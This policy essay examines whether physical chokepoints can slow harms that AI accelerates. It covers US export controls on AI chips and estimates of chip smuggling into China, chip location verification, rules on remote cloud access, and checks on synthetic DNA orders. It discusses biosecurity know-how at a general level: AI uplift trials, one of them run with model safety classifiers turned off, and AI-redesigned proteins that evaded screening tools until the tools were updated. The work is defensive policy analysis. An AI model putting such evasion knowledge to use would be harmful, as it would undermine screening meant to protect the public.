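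Some physical steps also delay only people who obey the rules. Suppose three of the four laboratory months in the ten-month project go on safety tests and official approval. Somebody who intends harm can skip those. If AI makes the digital work ten times as fast, the honest project drops from ten months to 4.6, and the harmful one from seven to 1.6. The real difference may be smaller, because secrecy slows an attacker by ruling out ordinary suppliers and open recruitment.

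This argument rests on the structure of the problem. Neither economic model contains an attacker, and Jones offers examples of harm but no data on it. But if harm can come before most of the new wealth does, people have to pay for protection out of today's income. In the talk, Jones says it is easy to justify spending a third of 1% of American GDP, or about $100 billion, on AI safety.

### Three routes to one blackout

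A slow physical step can limit a harm only if every easy route to that harm includes it. For example, suppose there are three routes to a citywide blackout. The times given for these routes are invented.

- Sabotage: study the grid (1 month, digital) → obtain explosives and reach the substations (5 months, physical) → blackout
- Break-in: find a flaw in the grid's control software and write a program to exploit it (12 months, digital) → blackout
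- Deception: choose an employee and prepare a false identity (2 months, digital) → win the employee's trust (6 months, at human speed) → blackout

Without AI, sabotage takes 6 months, deception 8 and a break-in 12. An attacker in a hurry chooses sabotage, which needs explosives. If strict control of explosives adds 20 months to sabotage, deception becomes the quickest route, so the policy gains the city only two months.

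If AI makes the digital work ten times as fast, sabotage takes 5.1 months, deception 6.2 and a break-in 1.2. The same control on explosives still works as well as before on the route it covers, but it gains the city no time, because the break-in is now the fastest route and doesn't require explosives. Attackers also care about cost, skill and the chance of arrest, so a full comparison would need to include them.

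*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) provides much more detailed maps of this kind for six risks, including cyber offence and sudden loss of control over AI. It traces each risk step by step from the first hazard to the final harm so that overseers can see where to intervene. They can use such a map to find known routes that a gate fails to cover, but not to confirm that the gate covers every route, because an attacker may find one that isn't on the map.

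Within a single route, the defender has the advantage. The attacker, like any producer, must complete every step, while the defender needs to block only one. Suppose a route has five steps and defenders have a 30% chance of stopping the attacker at each. A single attempt then succeeds about 17% of the time, but ten independent attempts have about an 84% chance of producing at least one success. Physical gates are valuable here because they make each attempt slower and riskier. A failed attempt to buy explosives may bring the police to the door, while a program that fails to break into one network can be run against another a second later.

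The hardest step on a route to harm is not always physical. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* examines programs that copy themselves from one computer to another. It identifies the main bottleneck as writing exploits that take control of widely used software without the user clicking on anything. Attackers' difficulty in writing these exploits may have prevented many worms. But the work is entirely digital, so AI can speed it up, and the attacker needs no scarce material that a supplier could refuse to sell.

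How well a physical gate covers a harm also depends on how broadly the harm is defined. Every nuclear explosion requires fissile material, but there are many more ways to cause mass death or frighten a government into concessions, and some don't require it. Controls on fissile material hold back a state that wants a nuclear deterrent even if hacking becomes trivial, because hacking is no substitute for the weapon. An extortionist only wants to be paid and will readily switch methods. Physical gates should therefore work best against people who need one particular weapon.

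A gate that covers only some routes may still rule out the worst version of a harm. Engineers can often restore power within days if an intruder has only switched it off, but the city may have to wait more than two years for replacements if saboteurs have destroyed large transformers. Controlling explosives would not prevent the blackout in the example, but it might keep the blackout from lasting years.

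That wait also makes the harm worse, because repair is a physical project with its own weak links. Equipment damage from an attack that takes 1.2 months to prepare could take years to repair, and AI would shorten the repair only as far as it could speed up the factories that make the equipment. Slow physical steps therefore delay recovery from every attack that breaks physical things, while holding back only some attacks.

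Controls on AI chips, unlike controls on explosives, target the tenfold speed-up itself. An attacker who wants that speed-up on any of the three routes needs a capable model, which somebody has to train on a large number of scarce chips. If the controls keep attackers from getting such models, they slow the break-in as well as the sabotage. They do much less against an attacker who has already downloaded the weights.

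## Have controls on AI chips worked?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, the longest trial so far of a physical chokepoint on AI. The results are mixed. China probably has less computing power than it would have bought without the controls. But smugglers had supplied perhaps a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025, and Chinese companies could legally rent the same chips in other countries until November 2026.

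### From design to data centre

Nvidia sends its chip designs to TSMC, which prints them onto silicon with ASML's lithography machines. TSMC or a packaging firm then joins each chip to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the chip from sitting idle. Server makers install the chips in computers, often eight in each, and the computers may pass through a distributor and a reseller before they reach a data centre.

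| Step | Main companies | How many firms matter |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, then AMD and firms such as Google that design their own | A few |
| Lithography machines | ASML | One, for the most advanced machines |
| Fabrication | TSMC, with Samsung well behind | One or two |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Three |
| Servers | Supermicro, Dell, Asus and others | Dozens |
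| Distribution and resale | Traders and brokers in many countries | Hundreds or more |
| Data centres | Cloud companies, AI developers, universities and others | Thousands |

The supply chain for advanced chips starts with a handful of companies and ends with many customers. A government that wanted to stop production altogether would have to deal with only those companies. But American export controls deny chips to only a few customers, so officials have to tell those few apart from the many who are allowed to buy.

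In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tells Tavenner (2026) why that is hard. Factories outside the United States make most of the chips, so American police and customs officers have few chances to step in. Designers also often don't sell directly to the final user, and each resale gives smugglers an opening.

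### Four years of changing rules

Early American controls covered chipmaking equipment or named companies such as Huawei. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted all chips above certain performance limits. Nvidia designed weaker versions for China that stayed under the limits, so the department tightened the limits in October 2023. It also blocked sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Nvidia responded with another weaker chip, the H20.

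In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. In April 2025, the Commerce Department extended its licence requirements to Nvidia's H20 chip. It lifted that restriction in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip.

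In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's computing power. The following month, Beijing allowed three of China's largest technology companies to buy it, according to Reuters reporting cited by the Washington Examiner. But large-scale imports did not follow. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, waiting to go to the mainland. Beijing had let some in, and several big internet companies had obtained roughly 10,000 each. American export rules already treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the Chinese government is the one keeping the chips in Hong Kong from reaching the mainland.

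### How many chips did smugglers get through?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of AI chip smuggling into China. Its median estimate is that, through the end of 2025, smugglers brought in chips with the combined computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then be sold in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total separately from each of these two steps.

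The diversion method starts with 12 alleged cases from indictments and news reports. They range from a college student with six chips to the Supermicro case, with about 80,000. Together they total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, Supermicro and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of that.

Epoch AI then lowers the figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and raises it because some smuggling goes unnoticed. A rough calculation uses the middle of each range. Three quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the missing Megaspeed chips and all the rest make about 190,000 H100-equivalents. If the reports are 80% accurate, that falls to about 150,000. If investigators and journalists have found a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is four times that, or about 600,000. Epoch AI repeats the calculation many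 times with random values from each range and gets a median of about 530,000.

The result depends mostly on that last step. In the rough version, a detection rate of 10% would give 1.5 million, and a rate of 80% would give 190,000. Epoch AI treats any rate in that range as plausible. It bases its middle value partly on detection rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (33%), but no one knows whether chip smugglers are as easy to catch as tax evaders.

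The resale method is based on the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors online, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips. One vendor described orders of 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. Epoch AI assumes that there were between 38 and 150 vendors in 2024 and between 20 and 200 in 2025, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It allows for larger sellers during the H20 ban of April to July 2025, when smugglers brought in more than $1 billion worth of chips, according to the *Financial Times*. It then raises the total to account for buyers who arrange their own smuggling instead of using a vendor.

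| Estimate of chips smuggled through 2025 | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| From diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| From resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined range is narrower than the range from either method because Epoch AI averages the two sets of random draws, so errors in one tend to cancel errors in the other. The narrower range is justified only if those errors are independent. Both methods use some of the same news reports, so the true uncertainty is probably wider.

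Other researchers have reached similar totals. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. Zakaria built on a 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security, and Epoch AI's resale method follows the same work, so the agreement is weaker support than two independent estimates would provide. Epoch AI estimates that about 466,000 actual chips were smuggled. Its H100-equivalent figure is higher because many of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell models.

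Epoch AI estimates that China's legal imports and domestic production come to about four times the number of chips in the alleged smuggling cases, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Adding the median estimate for smuggling brings the total to nearly 1.9 million, of which smuggled chips would be about a third. That share would range from a fifth at the low end of the smuggling estimate to well over half at the high end. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

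### Supermicro and Megaspeed

In the largest case of alleged chip smuggling, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the American server maker Supermicro in March 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. They were company co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang, and contractor Ting-Wei Sun.

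Prosecutors allege that from about 2024 the defendants directed a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for its own use, though it had nowhere near enough space to store or run them all. Brokers then sent most of them on to China, according to prosecutors, who also allege that the defendants used false documents and set up dummy servers for inspectors to find. Fox News gives the alleged value as $2.5 billion, including $510 million within a few weeks in 2025.

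A court has so far settled only a small part of this case. Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). The four counts include conspiracies to break export controls and to smuggle goods out of the United States (AsiaOne, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*), and Chang was still at large when prosecutors announced the case. Sun's plea is good evidence that there was a scheme, but it doesn't prove the $2.5 billion figure or anyone else's guilt.

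On 8 December prosecutors added a defendant, Shuwei Shao. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), prosecutors now allege that the group diverted servers partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate had treated Supermicro and Megaspeed as separate cases and added them together. If the cases overlap, the estimate may have counted some chips twice.

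Megaspeed's history shows how easily a buyer could pass the checks. The Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) recounts it, drawing on the *New York Times*. In November 2023, three weeks after Washington blocked sales to companies with Chinese headquarters, a newly created Singapore firm took over Megaspeed. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and no experience of running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. Alibaba, a Chinese company, then became a customer, and Megaspeed raised billions of dollars and spent them on chips. Sellers needed no licence because the buyer was Singaporean on paper.

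Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's own checks of its sites found equipment equal to about 86,000. Epoch AI estimates that Megaspeed diverted at most the missing 50,000 chips, and possibly none, since they may be somewhere else. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace how restricted chips reach China, and finds purchases by universities as well as shipments through third countries.

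On 3 December 2026 the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He said that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China but maintained that the company had obeyed the rules (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written testimony, Huang denied having believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips and argued that no company can stop smuggling alone (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

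Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations considers that the most important question of the week and found Huang's answers evasive. Nvidia may not know, since Megaspeed bought many of its chips from other companies, and nobody has produced an inventory of the chips like the one nuclear inspectors keep for uranium. Officials have also been slow. The government put a hold on some of the shipments in the alleged Supermicro scheme, but the scheme ran for about two years before anyone was publicly charged, which is long enough for a buyer to train several models.

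### Timing a chip's reply

Location verification means checking where an exported chip is. The cheapest way to do it from a distance is to time a signal. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the round trip takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply comes back after 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server.

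Suppose a company says its chips are in Singapore, where the server is. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 17 milliseconds, or at least 26 through optical fibre, where light travels about a third slower. A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't get it below this minimum, so a fast reply proves the chip is nearby. A slow reply might only mean that the network is busy, and a chip that never replies could be in China, broken or switched off.

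The idea depends on the key staying secret. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might extract the key, and suggest recognising chips by their hardware instead. In an early study, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy concluded that companies could add timing checks fairly cheaply through software alone, and recommended a central register of chips to go with them.

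CSET compared the alternatives in a 2026 report by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, using four criteria. A method has to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They looked at physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation, including satellite positioning, network-based estimates and timing checks. Only physical inspections and timing checks met all four criteria. The other methods all fell short on security, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

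The CSET researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how many diverted chips timing checks and physical inspections would find per dollar. Physical inspections did not find more in any of them. Even so, Feldgoise told Tavenner that timing checks have serious limitations, and would keep inspectors to follow up suspicious results. The simulation also did not estimate how many smugglers the checks would deter, which Feldgoise regards as unknowable. The main benefit of the checks may be to give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls, a list of places to look. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau's resources as extremely constrained.

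Congress has considered making such checks compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would require the most powerful chips to carry security mechanisms before export and would require exporters to report credible signs of diversion. A House committee passed its own version in March 2026, and in November negotiators were considering whether to include it in the annual defence bill.

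The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, told Congress in March that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could do the tracking. *MIT Technology Review* reported his account, which Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises. Nvidia did not comment, and Foster has nothing in writing. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres, and Huang told senators it would help detect smuggling. But because customers use the tool on their own chips, it would do little to detect smuggling by the customers themselves.

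The House version also has weaknesses. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, and it accepts "periodic" audits as one alternative to timing checks. In a blog post, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that a company could move the evidence before a scheduled visit. Rehman acknowledges having no legal background, but the allegations about dummy servers make the objection hard to dismiss. The requirement would also apply only to future exports, so it would not find the chips already in China.

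### Chips that Chinese companies rent

A Chinese company that can't buy a chip may be able to rent one in Malaysia and use it over the internet. For years this was legal. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, and confirmed that view in 2014. A provider could therefore let a Chinese customer use a chip remotely without the licence it would have needed to ship the chip to China.

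The government changed this on 16 November 2026 with an interim final rule, which took effect three days later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the seller knows the centre will supply a significant volume of computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The requirement also applies if the company's ultimate parent is in one of those places. Officials will decide each application on its merits.

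Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s, far too few to train a leading model. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's chips between linked buildings. A customer might still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators, though training a model across them would be harder.

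The obligation also continues after the sale. If a data centre in Thailand buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the limit, it needs a licence at that point. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. The rule exempts the systems that shops and social networks use to recommend products and posts.

Sellers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government thinks chips are likely to be diverted. American companies and their subsidiaries there are exempt as long as the seller reports the sale. The same rule makes it harder for Chinese-controlled firms to have advanced chips made at foreign factories and formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule.

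The US government spent four years controlling where chips went before it fully controlled who could use them. Customers can use chips over a network from anywhere, so controls have to cover who uses the chips as well as where they are. Use is harder to control than location, because a customs officer can open a crate, but a data centre operator has to find out who ultimately owns each customer, and Megaspeed shows how a change of paperwork can hide that. However, the operator can cut off a customer at any time.

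American controls still have gaps. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that they don't stop companies from selling chips to Chinese-owned firms inside the United States. One of these firms, Aivres, had been a main supplier to Megaspeed. Aivres is the American affiliate of the server maker Inspur, which is on a US blacklist.

### Did China end up with less computing power?

Nobody can observe how many chips China would have bought without the controls. One rough guide is Nvidia's statement to investors in November 2023 that China and other affected destinations had recently made up 20% to 25% of its data-centre sales. Two years later, by Epoch AI's estimates, smuggled chips made up about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's, which means China had about 9% of the world total, or 6% without the smuggled chips. Nvidia's figure measures recent sales while Epoch's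 measure total computing power, and American companies have increased their spending so much that China's share would probably have fallen anyway. But the drop is large enough that the controls very likely explain some of it.

Prices also suggest that the controls have made chips harder to get. Epoch AI notes that smuggled servers may sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and buyers would be unlikely to pay that if they could get enough chips legally. But a large technology company can afford to pay double, so for such a buyer the controls work more like a tax than a ban.

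The amount that got through is also substantial. Epoch AI compares its median estimate of smuggled chips to all the chips that xAI, a leading American developer, had at the end of 2025. If one Chinese company had all the smuggled chips, it could train models on a similar scale. In practice they are divided among many buyers, which makes a single very large training run harder.

The controls may have become less effective in 2026. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Tang and Tran (2026) judge that H200 sales help Chinese companies make up for their shortage of computing power in the short term. The H200 performs about as many operations per second as the H100, so the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong would provide nearly as much computing power as all the chips Epoch AI thinks smugglers delivered in two years. Letting them all in would undo much of what the controls achieved, so any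 shortage that continues while Beijing holds them back is partly China's own choice.

### Did the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Critics of the controls argue that they gave Chinese chipmakers a protected home market. A Chinese company that can't rely on Nvidia has a good reason to buy from Huawei, and those sales fund better chips. If so, the controls gain a few years but create a competitor that eventually makes them useless.

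China's behaviour since 2025 gives this some support, but also suggests that the controls are not the only cause. Beijing restricted the H20 after Washington allowed its export again, and let in relatively few H200s after Washington allowed those. Tang and Tran conclude that the H200 decision does not appear to have changed China's push to build its own AI technology. A government that turns down foreign chips has decided to build its own industry whatever the American rules are at the time. China announced that ambition in its *Made in China 2025* plan, seven years before the first broad chip controls. The controls may still have persuaded Chinese companies, which had been happy to buy from Nvidia, to go along with the plan.

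Chinese companies that want to make advanced chips also need the equipment to make them. Equipment controls cover a small number of huge machines, each of which needs regular servicing and comes from a single company, so smuggling one would be much harder than smuggling a server. China still can't buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. It can buy an older type, deep ultraviolet immersion machines, but a bill called the MATCH Act would ban these too. McGuire expects Congress to pass it by the end of 2026. Chip controls probably made Chinese companies try harder to make their own advanced chips, while equipment controls limited what they could produce. There is too little public evidence on Chinese output to tell which effect has been larger.

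### What are the chips doing?

Even a complete register of chips and their locations would not show what anyone uses them for. An article in Tech Policy Press pointed out in May 2025 that a chip in Singapore might run cloud services for an American company or help train a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

The controls also don't cover most of the world's computing power, because American companies own it and can buy as many chips as they like. They were designed to keep China behind, and the government can't use them to find out whether a training run in Texas is dangerous.

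Some researchers want to monitor directly how chips are used. Lifland (2026) proposes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that AI companies regularly report how they divide their computing power between, for example, research to make AI more capable, safety research and serving customers. Outside auditors would check the reports. Lifland argues that almost any agreement to slow AI development would need such audited reports, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

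The auditors would need a way to confirm what a chip is running without seeing a company's secrets. According to David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, researchers are working on tools for this, but the tools are not ready to use. If governments agreed today to pause the training of new models, they would probably have to shut the data centres down and send inspectors to make sure they stayed off. Better tools would let the data centres keep serving customers during a pause.

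## Can checks on synthetic DNA stop an attack planned with AI?

An inspector can learn more from an order for synthetic DNA than from a chip, because the customer has to specify exactly what to make, while a chip doesn't show what its owner will run on it. DNA is a chain built from four kinds of chemical units called bases, written A, C, G and T. Customers send a synthesis company a sequence of those letters, and the company builds the DNA and posts it to them. Many of these companies also make RNA, a close chemical relative, and DNA and RNA are together called nucleic acids.

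The case for physical checks is also strongest in biology. A model might help someone plan a biological weapon in an afternoon, but to make it, they would still have to obtain biological material, keep cells alive, avoid contaminating them and repeat any steps that fail.

*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), published by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, makes the fullest case for putting the checks on DNA. Its authors work at Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects, including some the strategy recommends. With research partners, they compared DNA with more than 200 other places to intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising. Almost every way of engineering a pathogen that could cause a pandemic requires synthetic DNA or RNA. A supplier can also learn far more about a buyer's purpose from a DNA order than from an order for petri dishes.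 And gene-length DNA is hard to make accurately, so buyers can't easily bypass commercial suppliers by making their own.

Synthetic DNA has fairly few suppliers, though far more than chipmaking does. IFP counts roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA, about a third of them in China, a quarter in the United States and 11% in the European Union. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a wider count of more than 700 providers worldwide. Companies that make only short pieces probably account for much of the difference, since IFP says there may be up to five times as many of them as gene-length makers.

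Checks on synthetic DNA leave more time to respond than checks on uranium. A DNA supplier still has the product while it checks the order, so it can wait to ship until it has an answer, whereas a nuclear inspector looks for material that has already gone missing.

### Checking the order and the customer

In synthesis screening, DNA suppliers check both the order and the customer. Software compares the ordered sequence with a database of sequences of concern, which are stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If it finds a match, the supplier looks more closely before deciding whether to make the DNA. The supplier also confirms the customer's identity and institution, reviews their publications and searches sanctions lists.

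Suppliers need both checks because an order that looks dangerous is often innocent. A vaccine laboratory has good reason to buy part of a virus, but a supplier should refuse the same order from a customer with no laboratory and no explanation, and perhaps call the police. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, guidance from the US health department, also recommends that suppliers verify the end user and keep records when sequences of concern are transferred.

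Comparing sequences is cheap, and free tools exist, but checking customers costs more. A study cited by IFP put the cost at $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI doing most of the checking. The AI-assisted check was at least as accurate. A gene-length order typically costs $70 to $210, so a human check adds 7% to 20% to the cost of a single order, while an AI-assisted check adds less than 2%.

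That cost helps explain why voluntary screening has stalled. A supplier saves money by skipping the checks, while the benefit of checking goes to the public. Microbiologists built the poliovirus genome from scratch in 2002, and *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes American practice since then as a series of reactive steps by companies and government. Leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to screen orders voluntarily. The health department issued its first full guidance in 2010, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*.

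Tests of the voluntary system have gone badly. IFP says that several studies, most of them unpublished for security reasons, found screening across the industry too weak to stop a determined buyer. A 2025 study reached a similar conclusion, but other researchers disputed its methods. IFP also had a short fragment of the Ebola genome delivered to its authors' shared office without being asked any questions. No one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so the worry is about what people will soon be able to do.

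### Examination scores and laboratory benches

AI models do very well on written tests of laboratory knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, written by virologists with doctorates, about practical situations in a virology laboratory, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). The format is demanding because the person or model has to pick out every true statement from a list. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that the leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists answering within their own specialities scored 22.1%. That model, OpenAI's o3, beat 94% of the experts, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026).

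A high score measures a model's own performance, which a user may not be able to match with its help. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no biology experience on problems that could be solved entirely on a computer. Some could use several leading models and others only the internet, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also did better than experts, who had the internet but no AI, on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

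The models working alone often did even better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Only ten of the participants took the written tests, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but the effect is too large to be due to chance.

Laboratory work gave a very different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far, with 153 novices, most of them undergraduates. They spent four hours a day in a laboratory for eight weeks in summer 2025. A randomly chosen half could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the rest had the internet but no AI. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off.

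The novices had to learn to measure small volumes of liquid, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy, and measure RNA. Nobody taught them how or told them which supplies to use. The main measure was the share who completed the three central tasks, which stand in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

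That result doesn't prove that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, but so few people finished that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Weaker evidence suggests some benefit. Of the people with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did it about six days sooner. A larger share of them also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

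| | Computer tasks (57 novices) | Laboratory tasks (153 novices) |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Accuracy of answers | Success at a typical task |
| With AI compared with internet only | 4.16 times | 1.4 times |
| 95% range | 2.63 to 6.87 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The two ranges barely overlap. Earlier laboratory trials were too small to settle the matter. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one with eight people that found no benefit from AI and one with ten that suggested a benefit.

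The same generation of models helps a lot with on-screen tests but little with laboratory work, partly because experts write the test questions in precise technical language, while a novice in a laboratory doesn't know which question to ask or when an answer is wrong. This mattered most in assembling DNA, where the models often gave incorrect sequences and supplies. People with AI first requested materials sooner, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

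Much of the skill is also manual and visual. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, presumably because a video shows what healthy cells look like and how to handle them. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. People who used AI more did not get better results, and the group's confidence in AI fell over the eight weeks, while the people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped.

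These results are already dated because the trial used models from mid-2025. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites later work in which leading models could accurately guide a user through reconstructing a live virus from purchased DNA. *ABC-Bench* (2026) finds that AI agents now match or exceed experts on tasks that combine biology with software. IFP's authors, whose employer helped fund the trial, would bet that all later trials of this kind will find a significant effect. That seems reasonable, although better answers from AI won't by themselves improve anyone's manual skill in the lab.

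The trial was also easier than a real attempt because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, so nobody had to get past a supplier. The trial tested beginners, but according to the review, people with some university training in biology are likely to gain more from AI because they can ask sharper questions and judge the replies. Bench work is a weaker barrier to them, so stopping an attack depends more on the check on materials.

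Even a large improvement in lab skill might raise the risk of an attack less than expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the trial found a fivefold benefit from AI. They associated that result with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. These are opinions rather than measurements, but they fit the idea that an attacker faces other obstacles.

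### Redesigned proteins

Screening software mostly checks whether a sequence resembles one already on a list. AI protein design programs create a new problem for it because they can propose a protein that does the same job as a known one but has a different sequence. Microsoft researchers call this paraphrasing.

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested whether DNA suppliers' screening tools could detect redesigned versions of proteins of concern. Working on computers, they generated variants with open-source design programs and ran the sequences through the tools, which missed thousands of them. The researchers then worked with others in the field to develop updates, which were added to suppliers' tools before the paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025. The updated tools detected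 far more of the variants, particularly those most likely to work like the original proteins.

A DNA sequence that evades screening is dangerous only if the protein it encodes still works, and a computer can only estimate whether it does. IFP reports that when researchers made a few harmless proteins redesigned in a similar way, the proteins did not reliably keep their function. IFP concludes that this kind of evasion is not the most urgent problem while many suppliers don't screen at all, but it expects better AI to reduce this margin of safety.

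The updates also don't help with a harmful protein that resembles nothing on any list. Natalio Krasnogor, a professor of computing who commented on the study for the Science Media Centre, called predicting such proteins a significant future challenge. Some developers are trying to screen for what a sequence would do instead of what it looks like. They can use the same advances in AI that created the problem, so it isn't obvious whether screeners or attackers gain more from them.

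### The American policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, 15 months after the deadline in the executive order that called for it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological threats, explains the policy's terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research, directly or through another grantee, will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and machines that make DNA in the laboratory, from approved companies called Adherent Suppliers.

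To qualify, a supplier must send every order of 50 or more bases through a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also confirm who its customers are, report flagged orders that it can't resolve, and keep records for at least eight years. The screening services report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.

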